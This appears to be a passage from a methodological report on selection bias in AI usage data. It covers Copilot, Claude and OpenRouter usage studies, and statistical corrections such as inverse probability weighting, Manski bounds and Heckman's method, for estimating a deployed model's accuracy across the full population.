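People seem to settle into a few uses. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of different purposes and subjects in a Copilot user's conversations fell by roughly 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters of that person's active days. Over nearly the same period, use of Copilot as a whole became more varied. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, sorted conversations by the work activities users wanted help with. Three quarters of use came from 20 activities in January 2024 and from 28 by September. They attribute this to a changing set of users, since individual users were narrowing their use.

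The narrowing could mean that people kept the tasks that worked and dropped the rest, or only that they lost interest in experimenting. Comparing activities gives better evidence. Tomlinson and colleagues had an AI classifier rate how much of each activity Copilot could help with, and activities with higher ratings were also more common in the records (a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of their share of use). But an activity may be common in the records because people do a lot of it, even if they use Copilot for only a small share of it.

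When a model improves, users may bring it harder tasks, so its observed success rate may not rise. Appel and colleagues expected this and warned that a better model might show no gain on their chart. METR's time-horizon estimate rose from about 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 to about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after Appel and colleagues' sample. Yet the average Claude.ai task was slightly easier by February 2026.

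| Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Education needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |
| US hourly wage for the task | $49.30 | $47.90 |

Anthropic attributes the change to causes other than the model's ability. Many students were on holiday, and a surge in sign-ups brought more casual users. Programmers were also moving from the chat product to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic appears in the API data. Meanwhile, the average value of tasks rose among API users. A team that looked only at the chat product would have seen demand shift toward simple questions even though the models were improving at difficult tasks.

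The mix also varies within each week. In 2026, personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, according to a later report by Anthropic. Appel and colleagues found success rates of 78% for everyday tasks and 61% for software. If those rates applied to personal conversations and all others, respectively, overall success would be 67% on weekdays and 69.5% at weekends. At the same rates, the shift toward personal use between November and February would by itself add 1.2 points.

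By June 2026, long agent sessions had replaced much of the conversation that earlier reports measured, and Anthropic changed its sampling and added new classifiers. Users gave Claude more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code than in its chat and office products, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. Any estimate of the task length at which Claude succeeds half the time would mean something different for the two products, because chat includes far more human correction.

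In the same report's survey of users about AI and their work, those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their careers. The sample of about 9,700 people excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks studied, so it misses people who had already tried delegating and given up.

Comparing usage with working time gives a better idea of which tasks people choose to bring to a model. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reported on 207,049 sessions by researchers. Data analysis took up an estimated 27.6% of their working time but made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions. Because sessions vary in length, this comparison is only a rough measure of use rates, and it doesn't show whether researchers chose data analysis because Claude was good at it.

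### Early users who stay with a model

Records from a service that offers many models can show which ones keep their users. OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 300 models through one interface. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the month they started using a model and tracked the share who were active in each later month. Someone who skips a month and comes back counts again, so a group's retention can rise as well as fall.

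Most groups of users shrank quickly, but a few early ones kept many of their members. About 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in month five, a much higher share than in later groups. Many users who started with GPT-4o Mini in its launch month, July 2024, also stayed, but few later ones did. The data end in November 2025, before most of the later Claude and Gemini groups reached month five, so comparisons with those groups rely mostly on earlier months.

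Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. In their account, some users have a problem that no model can yet solve at an acceptable cost. These users try each new release until one solves it, build their software around that model, and then have little reason to switch when other models catch up.

Testing this account requires knowing what users were trying to do and whether earlier models had failed at it. The researchers had no access to prompts or replies, and their records don't measure accuracy. They infer whether a model fitted an unsolved problem from whether its early users stayed, so their explanation can accommodate any retention curve. For example, they infer that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick fitted no unsolved problem because no group of users stayed with either model.

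A simpler possibility is that the people who arrive at launch differ from those who arrive later. Suppose 30% of a model's first users are building a lasting product and the rest are casual users. If 90% of the builders and 20% of the casual users stay, retention is 41%. In a later group with only 10% builders, retention is 27%, even though the model suits both kinds of user as well as before. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users differ from the start, which makes this a serious alternative.

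Other models in the study were heavily used without keeping a lasting group of early users. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most used models on OpenRouter, apparently because it was cheap and capable enough. DeepSeek's models processed more text than any other developer's open-weight models, but their retention was erratic, and some users left and came back two or three months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. Intermittent projects or a change in price would produce the same pattern.

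OpenRouter could test the explanation further without reading anyone's prompts, because it records which models each account uses. People who had been searching for a solution should have tried several models in quick succession before settling on one, and should have used the others much less afterwards. If the lasting groups instead consist mostly of accounts that already used one model heavily, the explanation based on unsolved problems becomes much less convincing.

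The study's lead author and one coauthor work for the venture capital firm a16z, and the others work for OpenRouter. They suggest that investors treat early groups of users who stay with a model as possibly the best single sign of a durable advantage. An investment firm has an interest in finding such signs, which is another reason to consider the retention figures separately from the paper's explanation of them.

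The records show users dividing their work among models. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the text that Anthropic's models processed, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Specialization theory predicts this kind of division, but differences in price or in developers' goals could also cause it, and the study has no data on retraining.

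### Thumbs-up ratings

User ratings may avoid the problems of an AI grader, but they may also be unrepresentative. Tomlinson and colleagues had thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for Copilot, but based most of their analysis on a separate random sample of about 100,000 conversations because they were concerned that the people who rate answers, and the tasks they rate, could differ greatly from the rest.

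The distortion can be large even if every rating is honest. Suppose 70 of every 100 conversations go well. If users rate 2% of the good ones and 6% of the bad ones, 44% of ratings will be positive. If they rate 6% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, 87.5% will be positive. A redesign that made the thumbs-down button easier to find could therefore look like a sharp drop in quality.

Ratings can still help rank activities if people's rating habits are similar across them. For each activity, Tomlinson and colleagues compared the share of positive ratings, in a second sample of about 100,000 rated conversations, with the completion rate from an AI classifier. The correlation was above 0.75, and both measures put writing ahead of data analysis and image generation. However, the correlation doesn't show whether the overall level is right, because it would be the same if the classifier's completion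 rates were 20 points too high for every activity.

### Driver assistance and road type

Crash rates for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises, have a similar selection problem. Drivers use these systems mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. The hypothetical figures below are for a system with a crash rate 10% higher than a driver alone on both kinds of road.

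| | Highways | City streets | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, driver alone | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.80 |
| Crashes per million miles, with assistance | 1.1 | 4.4 | 1.27 |
| Share of driver-alone miles | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of assisted miles | 95% | 5% | 100% |

The totals make assistance look 55% safer. To remove the effect of road type, an analyst can weight the system's crash rate on each kind of road by the share of miles that people drive there without it. That gives 40% of 1.1 plus 60% of 4.4, or 3.08 crashes per million miles, which is 10% more than the rate for drivers alone.

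If the system's effect varies by road, the answer also depends on which mix of roads the analyst uses. Suppose assistance cuts highway crashes by 20% but raises city crashes by 50%. On the roads where drivers now use it, it prevents 8% of crashes. If they left it on everywhere, crashes would rise by 40% on the mix of roads they drive without it.

The second figure is also much less certain, because city streets get 60% of the weight but supply only 5% of assisted miles. In the table's example, 100 million assisted miles would include only about 22 city crashes, so chance alone could put the adjusted rate anywhere from about 2.0 to 4.2 crashes per million miles. The rate for drivers alone is 2.8, so that range includes both a large benefit and a large harm from assistance. Comparing only highway miles would give a more precise estimate, but it would not cover city streets.

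Assisted and manual driving differ in more than road type. Drivers may also turn assistance off in heavy rain or roadworks, and owners of cars with the system may be older or have newer vehicles than other drivers. Drivers also take over when they see danger ahead. The 95 million assisted highway miles in the example would include about 105 crashes. If another 20 crashes happened within seconds of a driver taking over, and the manufacturer counted them as manual driving, adding them to the system's total would raise its highway rate from 1.1 to 1.3 crashes per million miles.

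## Statistical methods for estimating accuracy beyond the current users

Reweighting crash rates by road type, as in the driver-assistance example, is one case of a more general method. If a share s of a group uses a model, an analyst can weight each of the group's inputs by 1/s. For example, if 60% of the group uses the model, every three users represent themselves and two non-users.

Suppose a group has N people who would each bring one input. The model receives N × s inputs and gets N × s × a of them right. Dividing both numbers by s gives N inputs and N × a correct answers, which is what the developer would have seen if everyone had used the model. Adding up the groups gives

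**full-population accuracy = sum of (correct answers / s) / sum of (inputs / s)**

In the first example, group A's 90 users got 81 correct answers and group B's 60 users got 36. Dividing each group's correct answers by its use rate turns 81 into 90 and 36 into 60. That makes 150 correct answers out of 200, which is the true accuracy of 75% rather than the observed 78%. Medical researchers call this method inverse probability weighting, and *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) describes how they use it to compare patients who received different treatments without random assignment.

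The developer needs the use rates, which a log of inputs does not contain. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, calls a sample censored if an analyst can use it to estimate the chance that a case appears, and truncated if not. An employer that offers a model to its staff has a censored sample, because it also has a list of the staff who never tried it. A voice-assistant company's recordings are truncated unless it finds an outside count of speakers, such as a census. Errors in that count carry over to the weighted estimate. If the company believed 80% of group B used its product when the true share was 60%, the estimate would be 77.1%, and about two thirds of the bias would remain.

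Weighting also assumes that the model is equally accurate for users and non-users of the same type, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". The earlier example of clear and noisy recordings breaks this assumption, because group B's users tended to have clearer recordings than its non-users. An analyst who knows only group B's overall use rate would estimate 78.3% accuracy for the two groups together, when the true figure is 75%. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that no evidence can refute the assumption, because it concerns results nobody observed.

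### Use rates near zero

Weighting becomes unreliable when a group has very few users. Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 people each, the model is still 90% accurate for group A and 60% accurate for group B, and 90% of group A uses it. The table shows what happens as group B's use rate falls.

| Group B's use rate | Users in group B | Weight of each | Standard error of full-population accuracy |
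|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6,000 | 1.7 | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 2.5 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 7.7 points |

Group B's contribution to the variance is a(1 − a)/(4 × 10,000 × s), so it doubles each time the use rate s halves. In the last row, one answer moves the estimate for 20,000 people by 5 points. Zhou and Matsouaka (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, warn that a few weights this large can bias an estimate as well as make it more variable.

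Analysts often respond by dropping the cases with the largest weights or by choosing less extreme weights. One popular method, overlap weighting, weights each user by 1 − s. In the first example, that gives group A's users a weight of 0.1 and group B's a weight of 0.4, and the result is 68%. This estimate is stable, but it measures accuracy for a population made up mostly of people who could easily have either used the model or not, rather than for the full population. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) describes this change of population as a trade-off for lower variance. A developer who wants to keep wavering users might prefer the 68% figure.

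When a group's use rate is zero, its weight (one divided by the use rate) is undefined, and no other choice of weights helps because the data include no one from that group. This violates overlap, the condition that every relevant type of input has some chance of appearing. Distributionally robust optimization has the same limit, since it can give extra weight only to people who are in the data.

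### Bounds for people who never appear

Suppose half the population never uses a model, and the model is right 90% of the time for the other half. Out of every hundred people, the 50 users account for 45 correct answers. The 50 non-users could account for anywhere from 0 to 50, so accuracy across the whole population lies between 45% and 95%.

This is Manski's approach, called partial identification, which starts with what the data imply on their own and then adds assumptions one at a time. For accuracy, the formulas are

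**lowest possible value = observed accuracy × share observed**

**highest possible value = lowest possible value + share missing**

The interval is as wide as the missing share, here 50 points, and no number of additional inputs from the same half would narrow it. Additional assumptions can narrow it. If the model is no more accurate for non-users than for users, the upper limit falls to 90%. If the model answers yes-or-no questions and does at least as well as a coin toss for everyone, the lower limit rises to 70%. Assuming equal accuracy for both halves gives an estimate of exactly 90%, but someone who thinks people left because of errors will not believe that estimate. Manski calls this tradeoff the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people have reason to accept.

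A wide interval can still be enough to make a decision. If a hospital requires 40% accuracy from a model that suggests rare diagnoses, the model qualifies whatever its accuracy is on the missing half of cases, but a hospital that requires 80% needs more evidence.

### Hidden reasons for using a model

People often know something about their own results that the developer's records don't contain. The economist A. D. Roy described this problem in 1951 using a village where everyone either hunts or fishes, an example that Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues (2022) retell in *What Makes A Good Fisherman?* Villagers choose whichever occupation earns them more, so an analyst never learns what a hunter would have earned by fishing.

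For example, everyone in a village might earn 10 a day by hunting, while half would earn 5 by fishing and the other half 25. The average villager would earn 15 by fishing, but only the good fishers choose to fish, so those who fish earn 25. If the analyst knows only the villagers' height and weight, and these don't differ between good and bad fishers, every type of villager has a use rate of 50%. The weights are then all equal, and the estimate stays at 25 instead of 15. The same thing happens with a speech recognizer when people know how accurately it transcribes their speech and choose between dictation and typing accordingly.

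James Heckman's correction, from the 1970s, estimates the effect of such hidden knowledge. It assumes that an unrecorded part of a person's inclination to use the model is correlated with an unrecorded part of the result they get, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution. Under those assumptions,

**average result among users = average result for everyone of that type + ρ × σ × λ**

Here ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the unrecorded part of the result, and λ depends only on the use rate. λ is the height of the standard normal curve divided by the use rate, where the height is measured at the point with an area equal to the use rate on its left. λ is 0.20 when 90% of people use the model, 0.80 when 50% do and 1.75 when 10% do.

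The analyst first fits a probit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict who uses the product, and calculates λ for each user. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of users' results on their recorded characteristics and λ. Heckman showed that selection acts like an omitted variable, which the analyst can estimate and include in the regression.

Suppose a company scores transcripts from 0 to 100 and invites a random half of the population to try its recognizer. Among people without an invitation, 50% use it, and those users' average score is 84. Among people with one, 90% use it, and the users' average is 81. λ is about 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so the 3-point difference between the averages implies that ρ × σ is about 5. Subtracting ρ × σ × λ from either average gives the same estimate for the whole population, since 84 − 5 × 0.8 and 81 −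 5 × 0.2 both equal 80.

The invitation makes this possible because it affects whether people use the recognizer but not how well the recognizer transcribes their speech. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction. A free microphone would not meet it, because the microphone would also improve the recordings. The invitation also gives a simple test for hidden selection. It cannot make the recognizer less accurate, so if invited users get worse results than other users of the same type, the invitation must have brought in people for whom the recognizer works less well.

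### How fragile the correction is

Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, simulated data with known answers to show where the method fails. With 500 people, the estimated correlation had a standard error of 0.15 when the data included a variable that affected only selection, and 0.73 when they didn't. An error of 0.73 makes the estimate nearly useless, since a correlation can only range from −1 to 1. The method can still produce an estimate without such a variable because λ is a slightly curved function of the recorded characteristics, but the curve is almost a straight line over a narrow range of use rates.

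Assuming the wrong error distribution is more harmful, because the estimates can look precise even when they are wrong. In another simulation, with two possible outcomes per person and heavily skewed errors instead of normal ones, the estimated baseline of one outcome was −0.71 with a standard error of 0.04, although the true value was 0 and the simulation included a valid exclusion variable. An error in the baseline matters here because the baseline sets the estimated level of accuracy in the full population.

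Researchers have also applied the correction carelessly. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* and found that only four had potentially valid exclusion variables and only three clearly calculated λ as the method requires. *Foul or Fair?* (Puhani, 1997) recommends plain regression on the observed cases as more robust when λ is nearly a linear function of the other variables, even though selection biases that regression.

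The two-step method needs a continuous outcome, such as the transcript score, but a classifier's answers are either right or wrong. Bushway and colleagues find that the method has no simple equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes. Analysts can instead use a bivariate probit, which jointly models whether the classifier is used and whether its answer is correct, but this depends even more on having an exclusion variable.

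*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) applied several of these methods to one set of yes-or-no data from HIV testing in rural South Africa, where most people declined the test.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took the test | 45% | 33% |
| HIV rate among those tested | 27% | 16% |
| Estimate assuming missing at random | 28% | 17% |
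| Selection model (95% interval) | 37% (33–41%) | 21% (17–25%) |
| Bounds without assumptions | 12–68% | 5–73% |

Adjusting for age, education, household assets and other recorded characteristics changed the women's figure by one point, while allowing for unrecorded reasons for not taking part changed it by ten. The selection model relied on two things that affected participation: which interviewer a person happened to get, and a food voucher that interviewers offered late in the survey. Among women, 58% of those who received the voucher took the test, compared with 42% of those who did not. People who took the test after receiving a voucher were also more likely to be HIV positive, which suggests that HIV is more common among those who normally refuse.

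The survey managers did not assign the vouchers at random, and nobody knows the true rate, so the 37% estimate depends on its assumptions. The estimate for women was fairly stable when the researchers changed these assumptions, ranging from 33% to 39% whether they used either variable or both, and normal or other distributions. For men, they could not rule out that selection had made no difference.

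A random invitation can also narrow Manski's bounds without any assumption about distributions. Suppose 50% of uninvited people use a classifier and it is right 90% of the time for them, so the bounds are again 45% and 95%. Among invited people, 80% use it and it is right 80% of the time for them, so the bounds are 64% and 84%. Because the invitation was random, full-population accuracy must be the same in both groups and lie within both intervals, so it is between 64% and 84%. If the two intervals did not overlap, the invitation must have affected accuracy.

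### When only the best result is visible

In Roy's village, the outcomes determine the choice. The same happens when someone sends a request to several models, scores the answers and keeps the best. If two models are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, each model's winning answers score 5.6 points higher on average than all its answers. A regression fitted only to the winning answers would therefore overestimate both models' average scores.

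Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for this problem. They assume that each of k models has a score equal to a linear function of d recorded features plus independent normal noise.

In the easier case, the log records which model produced each result. The method starts with a guess at the k formulas, simulates the missing scores that would have lost to the observed one, adjusts the formulas to fit better, and repeats. It comes with a proof that the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations, and that the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of models, the number of features and the required accuracy. The features can have any distribution within a bounded range, and the selection rule can be more complicated than "keep the best", as long as the analyst knows it.

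This method needs no exclusion variable, but it does need the overlap condition, meaning that every model must have some minimum chance of winning for each recorded set of features. If a model never wins on legal questions, there is no evidence of how badly it does on them. The standard two-step correction would also be biased, because the same noise determines both the score and the choice.

In the harder case, the log contains the best score but not which model produced it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that unlimited data would still reveal all k models' formulas if the features follow a standard normal distribution and the model with the highest score is always selected. With finite data, the formulas must also differ enough from one another. For two models, their algorithm reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time. For more than two, it guarantees only limited accuracy, and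 its running time grows exponentially in a power of k.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou (2025), in *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?*, removed the limit on accuracy with less computation than an earlier improvement by Gaitonde and Mossel (2024), which searched a grid that became finer as the allowed error shrank. If the exponent in that search's running time is simply k, the number of models, then halving the allowed error with ten models makes the search take 1,024 times as long. Kalavasis and colleagues use the search only to get a rough first answer, then improve it with stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks. They prove that the descent converges from a good enough start. The running time of the rough search still grows very quickly with the number of models, and whether gradient descent alone could avoid this is an open problem.

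Even a perfect solution to the harder case recovers the formulas without matching them to models, so a developer would learn how good the models are but not which is which. Both cases also assume that people see the results before they choose, which excludes anyone who picks a service out of habit or on a friend's advice. Nor does the method fit answers that are simply right or wrong.

### Collecting the missing data

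Every method so far uses an assumption in place of data that nobody collected. The alternative is to collect some of that data, but each way of doing so leaves some people out.

| Design | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Gathering and labeling inputs that represent everyone, and replacing them as they age | What people would really bring, and how they react to errors |
| Random sample of non-users | A list of the population, recruitment and labeling | People who refuse to take part |
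| Paid panel | Payments for months | People who won't join, and departures that the payments prevent |
| Exit survey | Little money, but few replies | People who never started, and errors that leavers did not notice |
| Randomized access | Subsidized or withheld use for many people | People who decline whatever the offer |

The inputs in a fixed test set stay the same when users leave, so scores on it are comparable across model versions. But to build the set, a researcher has to guess what the missing people would have said or asked. The test set also cannot reveal adverse selection, as the home-buying example showed.

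A small sample of non-users can be more useful than a huge usage log. In the example where half the population is missing, if a developer collects one labeled input from each of 400 randomly chosen non-users and the model gets 60% right, estimated full-population accuracy is 75%, give or take about 2.4 points. Without the sample, it could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Refusals quickly reduce this advantage. If only 200 of the 400 agree, and the model is right for 60% of those, full-population accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 85%, before allowing for sampling error. The developer could save on labeling by using rivals' predictions as the correct answers.

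Paid panels follow the same people over time, so a developer can use them to separate the effects of users learning from the effects of users leaving. But payment may keep some members from quitting when they otherwise would have. This makes the accuracy figures more complete but the retention figures less realistic, so a developer should not take both from the same panel.

Exit surveys are the cheapest way to find out why people left, but they are a poor measure of accuracy. People who leave a product may misjudge how often it failed as badly as the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI saved them.

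Randomized access measures a model's accuracy for the people whom an offer persuades to use it. In the bounds example, 50 of every hundred uninvited people use the classifier and get 45 correct answers, while 80 of every hundred invited people use it and get 64. The invitation adds 30 users and 19 correct answers, so the classifier is right about 63% of the time for the newcomers, compared with 90% for the people who came unprompted. This calculation assumes that the invitation put nobody off and did not change the inputs that existing users submitted. It leaves out the 20% who declined. A larger incentive would reach some of them, as the food voucher did in South Africa, and randomly assigning incentives of several sizes would show whether accuracy keeps falling as more reluctant people join.

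### Separating model-caused drift from outside drift

A developer who sees the mix of inputs change also needs to know whether the model caused it. Ordinary drift detectors compare recent data with older data and raise an alarm when the two differ, whatever the reason.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector called CheckerBoard that works like an experiment. For some inputs, it replaces the model's predictions with labels assigned by a fixed pattern. In the simplest version, inputs with a feature value below zero get the label 0 and those above zero get the label 1, and the labels swap every 1,000 inputs.

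If correct predictions attract more inputs of the same kind, a class should become more common during periods when its labels are correct, but not when they are wrong. An outside trend would be unlikely to reverse each time the labels switch between correct and wrong. For each class and period, CheckerBoard compares how common the class is in the first 100 inputs and the last 100, then tests whether the changes differ between correct and wrong labels.

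In simulations with 100,000 inputs, longer periods made feedback easier to detect because it had more time to build up. Neither gradual outside drift nor sudden changes harmed detection much, unless the sudden changes came more often than the labels swapped. With no feedback, the detector still raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as low, but each test had a nominal threshold of 1%, so a single alarm is weaker evidence of feedback than its p-value suggests.

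The comparison included two standard detectors, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN, which monitored the inputs in this test, detected feedback caused by the deployed model more reliably than CheckerBoard did, but it cannot distinguish such feedback from outside drift. DDM, which monitors for a rising error rate, detected nothing in any test, because feedback can lower the error rate, as it does when poorly served users leave.

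CheckerBoard's greatest drawback is that it must deliberately give some people wrong predictions, which might be tolerable for music recommendations but not for medical diagnoses. It also failed completely on a credit card dataset in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, and it became less sensitive as the deployed model handled more of the inputs. It has to run before the mix of users settles, because a group that has already left produces no further change. The tests simulated all the feedback, even on the real datasets.

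A further problem for voice assistants and similar products is that users remember wrong answers. In the simulations, a region that received wrong labels in one period could grow again in the next. But a person who quits after a week of wrong answers will not be there when the labels swap. If people take months to give up, each period would also have to last months.

An A/B test can compare two acceptable versions of a model without deliberately introducing errors. New slang or a holiday affects both groups of users equally, so if their mixes of inputs start to differ, the versions must have caused the difference. The test can miss a flaw that both versions share, because the same kinds of people then leave both groups.

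### A procedure for a deployed classifier

Someone evaluating a classifier in use could combine these methods as follows.

1. Define the full population before looking at the log, including people who have left, people who never started and tasks that users do by hand.
2. Divide it into types of input as narrow as the records allow, and estimate each type's use rate from an outside count.
3. Report observed accuracy beside the figure weighted by one over the use rate, with its standard error. A large gap between them is evidence of selection, but a small gap does not rule out hidden selection.
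4. Where a type has no users, or so few that one answer moves the total noticeably, replace its estimate with the range from 0% to 100% and calculate bounds for the whole population.
5. Invite a random set of non-users and compare their accuracy with that of existing users of the same type. If it is lower, weighting has not removed the bias.
6. Spend the labeling budget on a random sample of people who are still missing, starting with the type that adds most to the width of the bounds. Record how many refuse, and keep them in the bounds.
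7. At the next update, leave a random share of people on the old version for long enough that they could give up on it, and compare who remains in each set as well as how accurate the model is for them.
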